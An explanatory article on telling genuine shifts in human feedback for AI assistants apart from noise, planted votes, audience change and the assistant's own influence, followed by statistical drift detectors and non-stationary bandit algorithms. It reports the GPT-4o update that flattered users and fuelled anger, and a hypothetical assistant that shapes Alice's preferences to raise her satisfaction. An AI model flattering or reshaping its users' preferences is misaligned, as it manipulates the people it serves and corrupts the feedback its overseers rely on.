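# Telling Genuine Preference Change from Noise, Manipulation and the System's Own Influence

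## Why the same change in feedback can have different causes

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's judgments of their answers, and many keep collecting those judgments after release to improve the assistant. Sooner or later the judgments change. Users who liked long, thorough replies start to mark them down, or a style that nobody liked becomes popular. The developer then has to work out why. People may want something new, the change may be chance, a group may be deliberately skewing the feedback, or the assistant may have changed the people it learns from. Research on this problem draws on statistics, machine learning and moral philosophy. It involves two questions that are easy to confuse: the empirical question of what caused the change, and the normative question of whether the system should follow it, which a developer may be unable to answer even after finding the cause.

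### The adaptive alignment loop

An adaptive alignment loop is a cycle in which a system acts, people give feedback, and the developer updates the system to fit that feedback. For a language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, each cycle starts with the model's outputs, often two answers to the same prompt. A paid annotator picks the better answer, or a user gives a score or presses thumbs-up. The developer uses these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an output. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to an earlier version. The updated language model produces new outputs, and people judge those.

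Engineers call the training part of this cycle reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Descriptions of it often stop after one round, but Bista notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that in production it is "rarely a single pass". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early version with repeated rounds. In each round, researchers added new comparisons to their existing ones, trained new reward models on the combined data, and used those models to train the next assistants.

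The rounds have since become shorter. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes an algorithm that updates the reward model and the language model in small steps as people's choices arrive, instead of retraining both from scratch. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the software company Cursor, describes a loop that turns users' reactions to a coding model into rewards and can release a new version every five hours.

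Live users give a lot of feedback in total but little in each conversation. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would add a heart emoji to a reply, which users do for about one message in a thousand. They describe such feedback as sparse, binary and "occasionally adversarial". A developer using it sees what users click and has to infer what they want. Because what the developer learns in one round affects the system's outputs in the next, the system and its users can keep influencing each other.

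### From choices to rewards

Most reward models that learn from comparisons rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a number, its reward r, and makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

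The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give A a 50% probability of being chosen, and that probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten to both leaves the probability unchanged. To train the reward model, the developer searches for rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose an assistant can answer most questions either in detail or briefly, and 70% of users prefer the detailed answer. This share fits a reward difference of 0.85 in favour of detail. Some months later the share has fallen to 55%, which fits a difference of 0.20. A developer who retrains the assistant on the new choices will give it little extra reward for detail.

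Users can realistically disagree about length. Bista observes that an answer one user finds detailed may seem verbose to another, and a single share does not show such disagreement. A lead of 0.85 fits a population in which every user picks the detailed answer 70% of the time equally as well as one in which 70% of users always pick it and the rest never do.

The formula above has no place for time. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, make one by letting the reward depend on the date of the choice, so that r(A) becomes r(A, t). Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, name the thing that moves. They let the reward depend on a person's "cognitive state", θ, which takes in preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's evaluation, and they build it into dynamic-reward decision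 processes, models of repeated choice in which the system's own actions can alter θ. A plainer name for θ is the preference state: whatever in a person determines how they would judge the system's outputs at a given time. In the Bradley-Terry formula it gives

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(A, θₜ) − r(B, θₜ))

Nobody observes θₜ directly.

If the model ignores time and the developer pools equal numbers of choices from the 70% period and the 55% period, the best single fit is 62.5%, which is wrong for both. The model can't represent the difference between the periods, so it treats the difference as error. Son and colleagues write that changes in preference "appear as label noise", as if annotators had made more mistakes. The model also gives old choices as much weight as recent ones.

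Making the reward depend on time removes that fault but introduces another, because any sustained change in the choices now changes the reward, whatever caused it. Son and colleagues list new information, a changed audience and social influence among the reasons preferences in a dataset shift. The time-dependent reward changes in all three cases, even though an audience can change without anyone changing their mind. A batch of fake votes would change it just as readily.

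### Five routes from 70% to 55%

Statisticians use "drift" for any change over time in the distribution that produces the data, whatever its cause. In the example, quite different causes can each produce the whole fifteen-point fall.

Users may have come to want shorter answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a novice whose preferences change as they gain expertise. People who have taken a course or spent a year in a job no longer need the background and want the answer straight away. This is genuine change, meaning a lasting change in the preference state that neither feedback manipulation nor the system's influence caused.

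Noise is temporary variation in answers, with no lasting change in the preference state. If the developer asked only twenty people each time, the fall from 70% to 55% is a fall from fourteen people to eleven, which is weak evidence of a real change. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove every temporary influence. The same paper lists urgency and emotional state alongside expertise, and a week of deadlines could make thousands of people want brevity until the week is over. Inattentive people who click at random pick each answer half the time, which pulls any majority towards 50%. Three quarters of the respondents would have to start clicking at random to produce the whole fall, which is hard to believe, but a smaller share could easily account for a few points.

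In feedback manipulation, some people deliberately skew the feedback so that the system learns what they want. Suppose 700 of 1,000 honest votes are for the detailed answer. If a group that wants the assistant to stop explaining some subject at length adds 273 votes for the short answer, the detailed answer's share drops from 70% to 55%, even though no honest user has changed their vote.

The assistant itself may also have caused the fall. Because 70% of users preferred detail, the last update made its answers longer. Users who enjoyed an occasional long answer may be tired of getting one for every trivial question. Or they may have learned the background from the long answers and no longer need it. The update may also have taught the assistant to pad its answers, in which case users' preferences may not have changed and they are giving worse answers lower ratings. All of these are system-induced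 change, a change in people's preferences or feedback that would not have happened without the system's own outputs.

Users who learned the background from the assistant know the same things as those who learned it on a course. Both groups now want the same short answers, and the shift is equally lasting. Only the source of the learning separates system-induced change from genuine change here, and the vote records don't include it. Carroll and colleagues say that anyone who claims influence has to answer the question "relative to what?" Their baseline is the natural evolution of the preferences, meaning how the person's evaluations would have developed without the system. Since the system did act, this baseline can't be observed.

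Finally, the respondents may have changed, or they may be using the scale differently. Suppose newcomers choose the detailed answer 80% of the time and experienced users 30%. If newcomers go from four fifths of respondents to half, the overall share choosing the detailed answer falls from 70% to 55%. User populations do shift like this. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English make up more than half of active users on ChatGPT's individual plans, and that users with typically female names account for most of the usage.

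The scale matters when the form offers more than a choice between two answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model a voter who declares both answers bad when neither reaches a personal threshold of acceptability. Suppose that 70 of 100 users at first choose a detailed answer and 30 choose a short one. Their thresholds then rise, and 55 now choose the detailed answer, 24 choose the short one, and 21 reject both. The detailed answer's share of all votes has dropped from 70% to 55%, but its share among users who still choose an answer is about 70%. A threshold can rise because people use the option to reject both differently or because what they require has genuinely changed, and it is not always clear which has happened.

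Each cause calls for its own response.

| Cause of the fall | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| Genuine change | Follow it: train on recent choices and let the answers get shorter |
| Noise | Average it out: gather more answers over a longer time and leave the system alone meanwhile |
| Feedback manipulation | Discard it: keep the planted votes out of training |
| System-induced change | Investigate the system: find which outputs produced the change before training on it |
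| Change in who answers or how they use the scale | Correct the comparison: set like against like, and settle whose answers and which standard the system should serve |

Following the new choices and throwing them out are opposite actions, and the figure of 55% gives no support to one over the other.

In real cases, the causes in the table can combine. An update that makes the assistant wordy may drive away experienced users who dislike it, which changes who gives feedback without changing anyone's preferences. A temporary dip in ratings can also lead to a lasting change in preference. If the developer mistakes a bad week for a new preference and trains the assistant to be brief, users may get used to brevity and come to prefer it.

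LMArena (2025), which runs a website where people compare the answers of anonymous models, found several possible causes mixed together when it looked for shifts in preference behind its changing scores. A new interface let people vote again later in the same conversation, with the winning answer carried forward into the next round. The mix of prompts had also changed. One type of prompt seemed to have become much rarer, largely because LMArena had replaced the model that sorts prompts into types. In a case like this, it makes more sense to ask how much each cause contributed than which one was responsible.

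### Knowing the cause and deciding what to do

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

Most of the causes above could explain the change. Alice's health may have improved, changing her view of what is worth giving up. She may be worn out and regret the order by morning. Someone else may have used her phone. In a second version, the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and the training favoured soothing her worries over nagging her about vegetables because soothing left her more satisfied. She ends up content with her diet and with the assistant.

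Even if the developer could establish which of these happened, that would settle the matter only if a stranger had used her phone. A tired Alice is still an adult choosing her own dinner. If Alice has genuinely changed her mind, this is the situation she foresaw, since she asked the assistant to refuse later requests because she expected to make them. Her later wish does not take priority just because it is later, but it is also hard to defend holding someone forever to an instruction they no longer agree with. In the second version, the final Alice approves of how the assistant changed her, while the Alice who gave the first instruction might be horrified.

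More mathematics would not necessarily help. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing only the story around such a case, while keeping its formal structure, can make influence that looked sinister look welcome. People go to tutors and therapists in order to be changed. This is why the table lists investigation, not reversal, as the response to system-induced change, and why "follow it" is only a sensible default for genuine change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues raise the same difficulty in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a study of people's choices about who should receive a donor kidney, asking whether AI should align with the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither.

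Chen and colleagues think that when users' standards have risen, training on the new verdicts may help if the aim is to track what users want now, but may hurt if the label was supposed to mark a fixed level of quality.

OpenAI had to make a decision of this kind in April 2025, after it released an update to GPT-4o. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and users in a small trial before release seemed to like the updated model. But the model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after the release started. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers and that the company was responsible for interpreting it correctly. Nothing in the account suggests that the users in the trial were careless or dishonest.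 They may well have liked the model, but OpenAI still concluded that releasing it had been "the wrong call".

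## Statistical tests that detect a change

A developer has to notice a change before looking for its cause. Nobody at a busy company reads every vote, so developers use a drift detector, a statistical procedure that monitors a stream of data and raises an alarm when the underlying distribution seems to have changed. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) traces such procedures to factory quality control and the charts that Walter Shewhart published in 1931.

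A detector can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or it can detect a real change late or miss it entirely. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. Making a detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay, so a comparison of two detectors is fair only if they have the same false alarm rate.

### Adding up the evidence

A Shewhart chart compares the latest observation or batch with a fixed limit. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), Xie, Zou and colleagues point out that this ignores the information in earlier observations, a loss that matters most when the change is small. In *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), Ewan Page instead proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM) procedure, which adds up the evidence across observations.

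Take the assistant whose users chose the detailed answer 70% of the time and later 55%. CUSUM processes the choices one at a time and gives each a score, the logarithm of how much more probable that choice is at the new share than at the old one. A choice of the detailed answer scores ln(0.55/0.70) = −0.241. A choice of the short answer scores ln(0.45/0.30) = 0.405. The detector adds each score to a running sum and sets the sum back to zero whenever it would go negative. With sₙ for the score of the nth comparison, the rule is

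Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + sₙ), starting from W₀ = 0

and the alarm comes when W reaches a threshold. Suppose the first three users choose short, detailed and detailed. The sum goes to 0.405, then to 0.164, and then would go to −0.077, so it returns to zero. Without the reset, a long quiet period would build up a large negative balance, and the evidence of a later change would have to cancel that balance before it could trigger anything.

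While the share stays at 70%, the average score is 0.70 × (−0.241) + 0.30 × 0.405 = −0.047, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After the drop to 55%, the average is 0.55 × (−0.241) + 0.45 × 0.405, or about 0.050, so the sum climbs.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the developer will tolerate. Statisticians measure their frequency by the average run length, the mean number of observations until an alarm when nothing has changed. A CUSUM threshold of ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ, so a threshold of 9.21 (ln 10,000) gives a mean of at least 10,000 comparisons between false alarms. At a gain of 0.050 per comparison, the sum takes about 185 comparisons after the change to reach that threshold.

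The same calculation gives the approximate delay for other falls from 70%, if the developer has tuned the scores to the fall that actually happens:

| Share falls from 70% to | Delay, alarm at 9.21 (false alarms at least 10,000 comparisons apart on average) | Delay, alarm at 13.82 (at least 1,000,000 apart) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48 | 72 |
| 55% | 185 | 277 |
| 60% | 410 | 610 |
| 65% | 1,590 | 2,390 |

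A stricter threshold that makes the guarantee a hundred times stronger adds only 92 comparisons to the delay in detecting the fall to 55%, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length. A fall of five points takes almost nine times as long to detect as a fall of fifteen, because the average gain shrinks roughly with the square of the change.

Xie and colleagues show the trade-off on simulated data whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 after observation 500, a shift too small to see in a plot. With the threshold at 2, CUSUM raised its alarm 60 observations after the change. Lowering the threshold to 1 would have detected the change sooner but also caused a false alarm at observation 112. How long a delay of 60 observations lasts depends on how often they arrive, and at one a day it is two months.

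When false alarms have to be rare, no detector can have a much shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, defined this as the delay when the change comes at the worst moment and after the least helpful run of data. As Tartakovsky and colleagues recount, he showed that the shortest possible worst-case delay is about ln γ divided by the average score after the change, and that CUSUM achieves it. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard.

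These results assume that the developer knows both shares in advance. The old one is usually available from past data, but the new one isn't. With scores tuned to 55%, the average score turns positive only if the real share drops below about 63%. If the share settles at 65%, the average is −0.015, the sum keeps returning to zero, and the developer could wait a very long time for an alarm. A rise to 85% would also push the sum down, so detecting rises requires a second sum with its own scores.

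The simple version also assumes that the comparisons are independent. Twenty-three choices of the short answer in a row are enough to raise the sum from zero past 9.21, and one user who likes brevity could make all of them in an afternoon. A developer can reduce this risk by counting each user only once per day.

The Page-Hinkley test is a popular variant of CUSUM that doesn't require a guess at the new share. A textbook chapter, *Change Detection Algorithms*, presents CUSUM as a running sum that the detector compares with the sum's lowest value so far. Page-Hinkley has the same form but uses simpler scores. Each choice of the short answer counts as 1 and each choice of the detailed answer as 0. From each of these values, the test subtracts the average of all values so far and a small tolerance, say 0.05, then adds the result to the sum. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds its minimum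 by more than a chosen amount.

Its weakness is that the average moves too. Right after the fall, the expected gain per comparison is 0.45 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.10. If the stream had only 100 comparisons before the change, then 200 comparisons after it the average has risen to 0.40 and the expected gain is zero. If the test hasn't raised an alarm by then, it probably won't. A slow change causes the same problem, because the average follows it. The developer must also choose the tolerance and the threshold by trial, without a rule as simple as ln γ.

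### A window that sets its own length

Another approach is to keep a window of recent observations and check whether its older part still resembles its newer part. A short window reacts quickly but contains little data, while a long one mixes old behaviour with new. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, present ADWIN, a method that adjusts the window's length automatically. The window grows while the data in it look alike. After each new observation, ADWIN tries the different ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by too much, ADWIN drops the older part, which signals a change. A second version, ADWIN2, uses less time and memory by trying only some of the cuts.

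"Too much" has an exact meaning. ADWIN drops the older part when

difference between the averages ≥ √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n(old) + 1/n(new)

Here n is the length of the whole window, n(old) and n(new) are the lengths of its parts, and δ is the highest false-alarm probability the developer will accept at each step. The threshold falls as both parts get longer. Suppose the window holds 1,000 comparisons from the 70% period and δ is one in 10,000, which allows at most about one false alarm per 10,000 comparisons. A fifteen-point difference then exceeds the threshold after about 670 new comparisons.

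CUSUM needed 185, so ADWIN is more than three times slower here. But with ADWIN the developer doesn't have to specify either share, and one detector covers rises and falls of any size. The formula is also conservative, since it has to hold for any data between 0 and 1. After an alarm, the window contains mostly data from after the change, which is convenient for retraining.

Gradual changes are harder to detect. If the share slides evenly from 70% to 55% over the window, a cut in the middle compares an average of about 66% with one of about 59%, a difference of only about half the actual change. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that every method that cuts up a stretch of data has this problem, because the right cut depends on when and how the distribution changed, which a developer who needs a detector doesn't know. They conclude that an alarm shows, at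 best, that the chosen pieces of data looked different.

### Comparing two windows

ADWIN compares averages, and an average can stay the same when the data change. Suppose users rate answers from 1 to 5, and at first everyone gives a 3. Later, half of them give a 1 and half give a 5. The average is 3 in both periods, though the assistant has gone from acceptable to divisive.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects this. It compares two windows of numbers, often one recent and one older. For every possible rating, it computes the share of each window at or below that rating, and its statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. In the example, every old rating is at or below 3, but only half of the new ones are, so the statistic is 50 percentage points. The test converts the statistic into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both windows came from the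 same distribution. It signals a change when the p-value is below a limit such as 0.01.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test handles one number at a time, but developers usually record several things about each vote. Suppose half the prompts are about code. At first the programmers who write them choose detailed answers and everyone else chooses short ones, and then the two groups swap preferences. Code still makes up half the prompts, and detailed answers still get half the votes. Separate tests on the topic and on the choice detect no change, because only the relationship between them has changed. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) lists this among the known gaps in common detectors.

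Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two records are. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first window, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between records from different windows. In this example, the similarity is 1 if two records have the same topic and the same choice, and 0 otherwise. Before the swap, half the records are code with a detailed answer and half are other topics with a short answer, so two records match half the time. Two records also match half the time after the swap, but no record from before the swap matches one from after it. The squared MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1, while two windows from the same period would give a value near zero.

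To judge whether an MMD value is large, the developer can shuffle the records between the windows many times and recalculate it each time. If hardly any shuffle gives an MMD as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. This takes a lot of computing, since two windows of 1,000 records contain about two million pairs. For long texts, the developer must also find a similarity function that captures what people care about, and a poor one can hide the change.

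The changes a test can detect depend on the data it uses. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs. For an assistant, the input is a prompt with two answers and the outcome is the user's choice. A test that uses only prompts and answers can detect that people have started asking about different things, but not that they now choose differently between the same two answers, which is the change a developer following preferences cares about most.

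Khan and Sadaoui also describe detectors that monitor a trained model's errors. Here, that would mean tracking how often the reward model picks the wrong winner. If it always predicts a win for the detailed answer, its error rate rises from 30% to 45%, and CUSUM on its errors gives the same sums as above. This method ties the alarm to the model's accuracy, which matters in practice. However, it works only where people keep voting, and it misses any change that leaves the error rate the same. Tests on the inputs don't need votes, but Khan and Sadaoui find that they may need a lot of data and are more prone to false alarms.

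### Drift that a pair of windows cannot detect

A two-window test can miss drift no matter how much data it has. Hinder and colleagues proved that a detector with unlimited data, and therefore no sampling error, misses a drift exactly when every possible event has the same average probability in both windows of every pair it compares. Replacing Kolmogorov-Smirnov with MMD or an even more powerful test does not help detect such a drift, because the two windows contain the same mixture of data.

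A detector that compares two adjacent windows of equal length as they slide along the stream together misses only drifts that repeat with the window's length. Suppose 64% of users choose the detailed answer on weekdays and 85% at weekends. Any seven days in a row average 70%, so a detector that compares the last seven days with the seven before them finds no change, though preferences swing by 21 points twice a week. With a fixed reference window, the detector still misses drifts that repeat with the length of the current window and have the same average as the reference period. If the reference window grows to include all past data, the detector misses only drifts that end before the comparisons begin and leave the distribution at its earlier average.

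To test the theorem, Hinder and colleagues built streams of 1,000 samples with drift designed to escape particular detectors. They ran an MMD test with 2,500 shuffles along each stream, recorded the smallest p-value, and repeated each setup 500 times. A working detector should produce a p-value near zero. On a stream that repeated in step with two adjacent sliding windows, the smallest p-value was usually between 0.27 and 0.39, far too high to signal drift. The same windows gave values of about zero on the streams designed to escape other kinds of detector. The results matched the theory in all but one case. Hinder and colleagues add that such hidden drift may be numerically unstable, so it might not stay hidden for long in real data.

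Running several detectors together helps, because the combination misses only what all of them miss. Seven-day and ten-day windows together would catch the weekend swing but still miss a daily cycle, which fits a whole number of times into both. Hinder and colleagues also note that methods that look for any change within a single window, without comparing its average with another window's, do not have this weakness.

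This weakness can be useful. Hinder and colleagues used pressure measurements to look for a leak in a water distribution network. The pressure varied with water use, which follows daily and weekly cycles. The detector picked out weekends when the windows were one day long, but mainly picked out the leak when they were a week long, because the weekly cycle cancelled out. A developer who knows that office workers and weekend users want different things can likewise choose seven-day windows, if nobody needs to detect changes within the week.

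### Checking all the time

An ordinary p-value is meant for a test run once. A developer who runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test every day with a threshold of 0.05 should expect about 18 false alarms a year from a stream that never changes. CUSUM avoids this problem because its guarantee covers the whole run, but the simple guarantee assumes that choices before the change are independent and come from one exact distribution, and real feedback varies more than that.

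*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) relaxes the assumption. Its method can be explained as gambling. Before each comparison, a new gambler arrives with one dollar and bets everything, on that comparison and every later one, that the share of detailed choices has fallen from 70% to 55%. A detailed choice multiplies each gambler's money by 0.55/0.70 = 0.786, and a short choice multiplies it by 0.45/0.30 = 1.5. If the share is still 70%, the bets are fair, since 0.70 × 0.786 + 0.30 × 1.5 = 1, and on average the gamblers together have as many dollars as there have been comparisons. After a real fall, the bets become profitable and the total grows quickly.

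The total after n comparisons is Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), where Lₙ is 0.786 or 1.5 and the 1 is the newcomer's dollar. Shin and colleagues call such a quantity an e-detector if, as long as nothing has changed, its expected value whenever someone decides to stop is no larger than the expected number of observations by then. This guarantees that if nothing has changed and the developer stops when the total reaches 10,000 dollars, the expected number of comparisons by then is at least 10,000.

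The guarantee holds as long as the chance of a detailed choice, given everything that came before, never falls below 70%. The share can vary above that level, and one choice can depend on another. If the share is 72% one day and 80% the next, the bets are worse than fair and the gamblers lose money. The guarantee also holds for an average of e-detectors, so a developer unsure how far the share might fall can run four, tuned to 65%, 60%, 55% and 40%, and raise the alarm when their average reaches 10,000. At worst, one of them has to reach 40,000 by itself, which adds only about 28 comparisons to the delay for a fall to 55%.

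Conformal martingales, which Shin and colleagues treat as a special case, don't need a baseline share. The detector ranks each new observation by how unusual it is compared with all earlier ones. If the order of the data carries no information, every rank is equally likely, and nobody can make money by betting on the ranks. If a bettor's winnings keep growing, that is evidence that the order matters and something has changed. But a weekend rhythm also makes the order matter, so the detector may raise an alarm over a pattern that has been there for years. Choosing a measure of how unusual an observation is can also be tricky.

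An e-detector's alarm level of 10,000 can be far stricter than necessary, and a developer with plenty of data from before the change may be able to calibrate a lower one and get a faster alarm. Shin and colleagues also describe a stronger guarantee, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. With that guarantee, the detection delay typically grows without limit the longer the stream has run before the change. For an assistant that will collect feedback for years, accepting an occasional false alarm is probably better, though that depends on how much harm each one does.

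### Why an alarm does not identify the cause

Shin and colleagues tried one of their detectors on the points by which the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team, won or lost each game from 2010 to 2018. They set the guarantee at 1,000 games between false alarms, more than ten regular seasons, and the alarm came during the 2014–15 season. A likely cause is LeBron James's return to the team in 2014. But the detector had only the point differences, and a new coach or a run of weak opponents could have changed them in the same way.

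Likewise, an alarm about an assistant only makes it less likely that the fall from 70% to 55% is due to chance in who voted and how. If a week of deadlines makes everybody impatient, the distribution of votes really does change, so the alarm is correct even though nobody's preferences have changed for good. Khan and Sadaoui write that a new pattern has to stay stable for some time before it counts as drift and not noise, but planted votes can also be stable if the people behind them are patient. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces a separate test for drift that a model causes through its own predictions, because ordinary detectors cannot tell it from any other drift.

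Researchers often cannot confirm that an alarm was right. They usually judge a detector by whether a model that retrains after each alarm becomes more accurate, but *The Window Dilemma* shows that this proves little. On a widely used set of electricity data, a simple classifier was right 76.3% of the time, and adding ADWIN raised this to 82.3%. Always predicting that the correct answer would be the same as the previous one was right 84.8% of the time. In data like these, where each answer resembles the one before, frequent retraining helps whether or not the detector has found a real change.

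Some procedures are meant to identify the kind of change as well as detect it. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe methods in which the developer lists the possible changes in advance, each with the distribution it would produce. A version by the statistician Tze Leung Lai raises the alarm for one kind of change only when the evidence for it exceeds the evidence for every other kind by a set margin. This could distinguish a fall to 55% from a fall to 40%. But if new preferences and planted votes would both lead to 55%, any given sequence of votes has the same probability under both explanations. The evidence for one then never exceeds the evidence for the other, however many votes come in, so the procedure never identifies either. To tell them apart, the developer needs data that would differ between the two, such as who cast the votes.

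## Learning algorithms that follow moving preferences

A developer who can't tell why votes have changed can still build a system that keeps up with them. Researchers usually study this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, sees the reward for that option only, and tries to maximize its total reward. For an assistant, the options could be a detailed and a short answer, with a reward of 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. The learner has to divide its choices between exploitation, which means picking what has worked best so far, and exploration, which means trying the alternatives. If preferences can change, the learner has to keep exploring, because an answer that users rejected last year may be the best one now.

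### The cost of falling behind

Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with some benchmark. Static regret uses the best single option over the whole period. Dynamic regret uses the best option at each moment:

dynamic regret = sum over all rounds t of (expected reward of the best option at t − expected reward of the chosen option at t)

Suppose detailed answers satisfy 70% of users and short answers satisfy 50% for 1,000 conversations, and then the percentages swap for the next 1,000. An assistant that always answers in detail satisfies about 1,200 users. No fixed choice does better, so its static regret is zero. Switching at the right moment would have satisfied 1,400, so its dynamic regret is 200.

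How low dynamic regret can go depends on how much the rewards change. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, use two measures. L is the number of switches plus one, so it counts the periods without change. Δ is the total variation: for each round, take the largest change in any option's expected reward, then add these up. The swap above has L = 2 and Δ = 0.2. Over T rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the best achievable dynamic regret is the smaller of

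√(LT) and Δ^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √T

No algorithm can improve on these rates, even one that knows L and Δ in advance. For a million conversations they give the following rough sizes:

| Change over a million conversations | Rate from the number of switches | Rate from total variation |
|---|---|---|
| One sudden fall of 15 points | 1,400 | 6,300 |
| The same fall, spread evenly over the whole period | 1,000,000 | 6,300 |
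| 100 sudden swings of 15 points each | 10,000 | 25,700 |

Counting switches gives the better guarantee when preferences change suddenly and rarely. A slow drift counts as a new switch in every round, so counting switches gives no guarantee there, and total variation is the useful measure.

If the number of switches is fixed, four times as many conversations only double the regret, so the average loss per conversation halves. But an assistant may be in service for years while preferences keep changing. If they switch once every 10,000 conversations, L grows in proportion to T, and the average loss levels off at roughly √(1/10,000), or one lost thumbs-up per hundred conversations.

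An algorithm that can adapt to change has more regret even while nothing changes. If the rewards are fixed and one option is clearly better, a good algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of T, because it tries the worse options less and less. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √T once rewards can switch. An algorithm that achieves logarithmic regret when rewards are fixed can incur regret on the order of T/log T after a switch, because it hardly ever tries the options it has rejected and can fail to detect that one has improved. An assistant that follows its users' changing preferences therefore has to keep giving some of them answers that most people currently dislike.

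### Forgetting old evidence

Many bandit algorithms use an upper confidence bound (UCB). They add an uncertainty bonus to each option's average reward so far and pick the option with the highest total. The bonus is proportional to √(log t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried the option, so the learner returns to options it has rarely tried.

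The average causes trouble after a change. Garivier and Moulines simulated 10,000 rounds with three options. The first paid off 50% of the time and the second 30%. The third paid off 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it paid off 90%. Ordinary UCB found the improved third option quickly, because it had tried that option so rarely that the bonus was still large. When the third option got worse again, UCB took a very long time to leave it. By a rough calculation, after 2,000 plays at 90%, the option's average stays above 50% for another 8,000 plays at 40%, and only 5,000 rounds remained.

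Passive forgetting limits the influence of old rewards without trying to detect a change. Garivier and Moulines introduced sliding-window UCB, which calculates its averages and bonuses from only the last w rounds. Discounted UCB, an earlier proposal, keeps every reward but multiplies its weight by a factor γ, slightly below 1, each round. In the simulation, both adapted much faster than ordinary UCB, though Garivier and Moulines had tuned them to the length of the run and the number of switches.

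Choosing w is a compromise. With S switches, the number of times sliding-window UCB picks a given option when it isn't the best is at most about

C × T × log(w) / w + w × S

where C depends on how far apart the options are. The first term is the cost of a short memory. The learner keeps losing the evidence that an option is bad and has to test it again. The second is the cost of a long one, since each switch can leave up to w rounds of misleading data. The sum is smallest when w is proportional to √(T log T / S), so if preferences switch four times as often, the best window is about half as long. A developer would have to know the number of future switches to set it.

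Exploring more does not make up for failing to forget old data. In *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) consider a learner that averages all its data and explores at random at a fixed rate. In the first half of the run, option 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and option 2 gives 0. Then option 2 starts to give 1. Its average reaches 0.5 only when the learner has seen as many ones as zeros from it. Exploring more often collects ones faster after the change, but it also collects more zeros beforehand. The learner's regret over T rounds is at least T/8 at any exploration rate.

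Windows avoid this trap, but Mendelson and Tadmor proved that for every window length there is a problem with at most one switch on which sliding-window UCB has regret of at least the order of T^(2/3). Other algorithms can guarantee roughly √T. This is compatible with the better rate that Garivier and Moulines found, because their rate assumes a fixed difference between the options. In the hard cases, the difference is so small that a learner with a limited memory has to keep rediscovering it. For two options and a million rounds, the proven lower bound on regret is only about 1,500, so the result is more a concern for very long runs than a reason to avoid windows.

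### Restarting after an alarm

An active method keeps all its data until a drift detector such as CUSUM raises an alarm, then discards the data and starts learning again. While preferences are stable, it is as accurate as a method with a long memory, and after an alarm it has no stale data. However, a false alarm discards good evidence, and a missed change leaves the learner with an old average that nothing corrects. The learner also has to keep trying options it has stopped choosing, because the detector needs recent data on them.

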